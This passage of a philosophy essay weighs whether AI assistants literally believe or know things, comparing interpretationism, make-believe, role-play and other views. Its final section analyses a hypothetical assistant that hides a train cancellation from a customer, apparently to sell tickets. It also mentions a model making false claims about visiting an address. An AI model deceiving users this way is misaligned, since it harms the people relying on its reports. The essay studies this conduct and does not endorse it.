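In March 2025 Schwitzgebel asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. The model first answered iron, then listed the elements in order and concluded that the answer was cobalt. Schwitzgebel judged that it probably had no belief* about this, though he thought models of that time were already stable on common knowledge such as the capital of France.

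Other researchers want to extend the technical sense to the network's internals. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls for interpreting a system's mechanisms as well as its behaviour in terms of attitudes such as belief, desire and subjective probability. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* describes such attributions as a way to answer practical questions, including how to steer a model and when to trust it. For these purposes, a definition needs to be useful but need not match everyday usage.

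A critic who thinks that researchers have merely defined a new property has no complaint as long as everyone understands that "belief*", with an asterisk, refers to that property and not to belief in the ordinary sense. Schwitzgebel expects people to drop the asterisk, until the new use seems to be simply what "believes" means. In the meantime, newspaper readers may take a researcher's report of a belief* to mean that she has discovered an ordinary belief.

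### Metaphor and loose talk

We call the stock market nervous without thinking that it feels anything. If "the assistant believes that Lyon is in France" is a similar metaphor, it works when the assistant resembles a believer in the way the speaker has in mind, for instance by giving the same answer tomorrow. It is a poor metaphor if the assistant says that Lyon is in Switzerland when someone rephrases the question.

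Cappelen and Dever argue that people don't speak of chatbots in this way. In one of their examples, a man says his refrigerator is angry with him. When a friend asks whether refrigerators can get angry, he takes it back and explains that the ice machine keeps turning off. In another, a traveller says ChatGPT told her how to get from Heathrow to central London. When a friend asks whether it really tells people things, she says yes and describes the detailed instructions. Cappelen and Dever also note that we can say "Simon and ChatGPT both answered our question", whereas "Simon and the stock market are both nervous" would be a joke.

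However, Cappelen and Dever made up these conversations, and the verbs in them are "tell", "find", "converse" and "answer". We use "tell" even of a road sign, which can tell us the way to London. "Believes" may behave differently, and the speaker in Hullman's seminar withdrew it at the first objection. Researchers could test this by asking a few hundred users whether their assistant *really* believes what they have just said it believes. If most of them took the claim back, the metaphorical reading would be much more plausible for "believes" than it is for "answers".

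### Make-believe

Like Hattiangadi and Schoubye, Mallory thinks that a chatbot's output is meaningless and that people learn from it through a kind of pretence (*Fictionalism about Chatbots*, 2023). Mallory uses the philosopher Kendall Walton's account of make-believe, on which real objects serve as props, like the newspapers in Oza's example of the bank robbers. In this pretence, users should imagine that someone has said the text that appears on their screen.

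We can learn about the real world from such a game. We have to imagine Italy as a boot to understand that Crotone is on its arch, but we learn where to find the town. According to Mallory, "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm" is also literally false and true only in the game, but it can still help someone get to the cinema on time. Mallory writes about what chatbots of 2023 said, but we can extend the account to belief. It is true in the game that the assistant believes that Lyon is in France if, given its replies, we are meant to imagine this, and false if we are meant to imagine that it believes something else.

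Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room while she typed to ELIZA, and he thought she was deluded. Mallory's account offers a kinder view, comparing her to a theatregoer who cries when a character dies. If she had thought the program was an intelligent being, she might have worried about switching it off at night.

Cappelen and Dever object that pretending takes effort and leaves the players some freedom. If a stick breaks in a game of knights, the children can decide that the sword has broken too, or that it is still whole. But no user decides that the assistant's "Madrid is the capital of Spain" will count as a question about Hitchcock films. This objection is less damaging than it seems, because a game we use to find things out needs fixed rules. When we treat Italy as a boot to explain where Crotone is, we aren't free to move the town to the heel.

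Their better objection is that people who are pretending usually know it, and users don't think they are pretending. Shevlin cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, in which roughly a third said they had at some point believed their chatbot was sentient or conscious. The question was about consciousness, not about whether chatbots have beliefs, but these people were hardly pretending. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded. The survey suggests there may be a great many of them. If so, make-believe is a better explanation of how people could sensibly talk about chatbots than of how they all actually do.

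### The model as an actor

In Mallory's account, the user pretends, whereas Shanahan and two colleagues proposed in 2023 that we think of the model as playing a part. On their reading, "The assistant believes that Lyon is in France" means that the character believes it. The sentence is true if the model keeps producing what a character with that belief would say, and false if the character believes that Lyon is in Spain.

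This reading works best when a model generates strange statements about itself. Shevlin describes a Claude model that Anthropic put in charge of a vending machine business. It generated claims that it had visited an address in person and that it would deliver goods to customers wearing "a blue blazer and a red tie". The mention of a blazer makes sense if it is about a character, who can own one even though the system had no body to wear it.

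But an actor who plays a fool has to know what a fool would say and intend to say it. Cappelen and Dever conclude that if we accept the role-play view, we avoid attributing one belief about Madrid to the model but have to attribute to it many beliefs and plans about how to play someone who has that belief. Shevlin thinks the view doesn't explain why our predictions about the assistant's character succeed if nothing behind it has a mind. We can predict how characters in novels will behave because their authors have minds and know how such people would behave.

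Role-play might not need an actor with beliefs. In the game exquisite corpse, each player adds to a story or picture after seeing only a fragment of it, and the result often makes sense although nobody planned it. Shevlin thinks this comparison suits a base model, whose voice changes, better than an assistant that keeps the same manner while it searches the web and takes in new information. A defender can also say that "role-play" is only a metaphor, and Shanahan and his colleagues did present it mainly as a useful way of thinking. Read that way, it doesn't need an actor with beliefs, but it also doesn't explain why the predictions work.

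### True, or only appropriate?

Shevlin asks both whether attributions are true and whether it is appropriate for users to make them. People who see language models as mindless machines answer no to both questions. Those who see them as mere role-players think the attributions are false but often appropriate. Shevlin finds it more promising to view language models as minimal cognitive agents, in which case some attributions of belief, desire and intention may be both true and appropriate.

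Even the sceptics in this scheme say the attributions are *false*. Someone who thinks they are senseless has to reject the question of whether they are true, but can still answer the question of whether they are appropriate. If a lonely user takes comfort from the words "it believes in me", we can ask whether a company should encourage her to use them, whatever we think about their meaning.

Shevlin's case for minimal agents depends on a difference between mental words. We apply "believes" mainly because of stable patterns of behaviour, without asking about the mechanism, whereas "nausea" is tied to particular bodily processes. He compares this to the way "fly" covers aeroplanes but "swim" doesn't easily cover submarines, which is Dijkstra's example. An AI assistant may therefore have beliefs without being capable of nausea.

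Shevlin also suggests that belief varies along several dimensions. People with Capgras delusion are convinced that an impostor has replaced a close relative, but they don't integrate this conviction into their wider picture of the world. The philosopher Andy Egan has suggested that such delusions are halfway between belief and imagination. A model's state might likewise respond to evidence as a belief does but lack a belief's emotional weight. One objection is that a chess computer's states also resemble beliefs in some ways. Shevlin answers that those states concern only chess, while a language model's cover almost everything people write about and can combine to produce new conclusions. This distinguishes the two machines, but it doesn't establish how much resemblance is enough to say simply that the assistant believes something.

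### Does the answer depend on the framework?

Perhaps no single standard settles whether an AI system believes or knows something. Leighton makes a similar argument about speaking in *Do LLMs Speak?*. When a model writes that the capital of France is Paris, people with different theories can agree that the sentence supports the conclusion that Paris is in France, and that the model adjusts when someone corrects it. They disagree about whether the sentence is about Paris. Followers of Grice require a speaker with certain intentions, and other philosophers require a causal link to the city or a state with a biological function. For pragmatists, it can be enough that the sentence belongs to a practice in which people challenge and correct such claims. Leighton recommends asking in what sense, and for which purposes, a model takes part in language.

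Leighton doesn't treat belief in the same way, and takes it as widely agreed that language models have no beliefs, which an interpretationist may well dispute. There is also a reason not to say that the sentence about Lyon is true in an interpretationist's sense of "believes" and borderline in Schwitzgebel's. The two disagree about an assistant without experiences, and they couldn't disagree if each meant something different by the word. They seem to have rival theories of one thing, as people once had rival theories of heat. Words such as "quasi-belief" and "belief*" are different, because they mean whatever their inventors decided.

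### "It knew the answer was wrong"

Suppose the railway company's assistant looks up the first train and finds it is cancelled. It then tells Nina that the train is running, and she buys a ticket. When she sees the assistant's log, she says, "The model knew the answer was wrong and gave it anyway."

This isn't yet an accusation of lying. On a common definition, a liar asserts something she believes to be false and intends her listener to believe it. A teacher who writes a wrong answer on the board for the class to correct also knows it is wrong and gives it anyway, but she doesn't intend the class to believe it. The table applies each reading to Nina's sentence and then to the charge of lying.

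| Reading | What Nina's sentence says | What would count against it | Did the model lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretationism | Knowledge of the cancellation is part of the best explanation of its behaviour | It reports cancellations at random | Yes, if the best explanation includes an intention to mislead her |
| Schwitzgebel's superficialism | It acted, thought and felt like someone who knew | Its other reactions don't fit | At best an in-between case, if it has no experiences |
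| Cappelen and Dever's view | What it would say of a ticket clerk | Whatever would clear the clerk | Yes, if a clerk would have been lying |
| Quasi-belief | It behaved as someone who knew would behave | It reports cancellations at random | It quasi-lied, and may or may not have lied |
| Technical sense | It met the researchers' conditions for knowing | It fails their tests | Only in a technical sense, which must also define the intention |
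| Metaphor | It was like a clerk who knew | The likeness is poor | No, but the effect on Nina was similar |
| Make-believe | In the game, the character knew | The text calls for a different story | Only in the game |
| Role-play | The character it played knew | It was playing a clerk who had misread the timetable | The character did |

On the literal readings, one reply is not enough to support the charge of lying. If the assistant reports the cancellation to people who have already bought tickets and hides it only from people who might still buy one, an aim of selling tickets explains the pattern much better than a random fault does. Shevlin similarly thinks that labels such as "deceit" are appropriate when they track stable patterns of behaviour across contexts, rather than a single odd reply.

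The model might not be blameworthy even if it literally lied. Leighton distinguishes a system that responds to the norms of conversation, for instance by correcting itself, from a speaker who can be held accountable for what she says. Someone could accept that the assistant lied and still think only the company owes Nina an apology.

On the role-play reading, the model can still deceive people. An actor who speaks a false line on stage isn't lying, because the audience knows it is watching a play. But an actor who took over a real ticket counter, played a dishonest clerk and sold Nina a ticket for a cancelled train would have deceived her. On the make-believe reading there is no actor, so any real deception must be the work of people. If managers knew that the assistant hid cancellations and left it running because it sold tickets, they deceived their customers with it.

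If Nina's sentence is senseless, then "The model lied" is senseless too, and so is the company's defence that the model honestly believed the train was running. Her colleague also can't reassure her that the model didn't lie, because it doesn't know anything, since that would be equally senseless.

Much of her complaint would still hold. The reply was wrong, the log already contained the cancellation, and she paid for a ticket she couldn't use. Engineers could find out whether the log entry influenced the reply and whether training had rewarded replies that sold tickets. They could describe all this without saying that the model knew or wanted anything, and a court could use their findings to decide what the company owes her.

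Nina's colleague would still want to distinguish this case from one in which the assistant repeated a mistake from an out-of-date timetable, because the two faults need different repairs. He can say that the system received the correct information in the first case but contradicted it in its reply, and that it never received the information in the second. Many people would explain "It knew the answer was wrong" in much the same words. He may think that "knew" suggests far more than this, but if Nina uses it to mark the difference between the two cases, she has made a claim that could be false.
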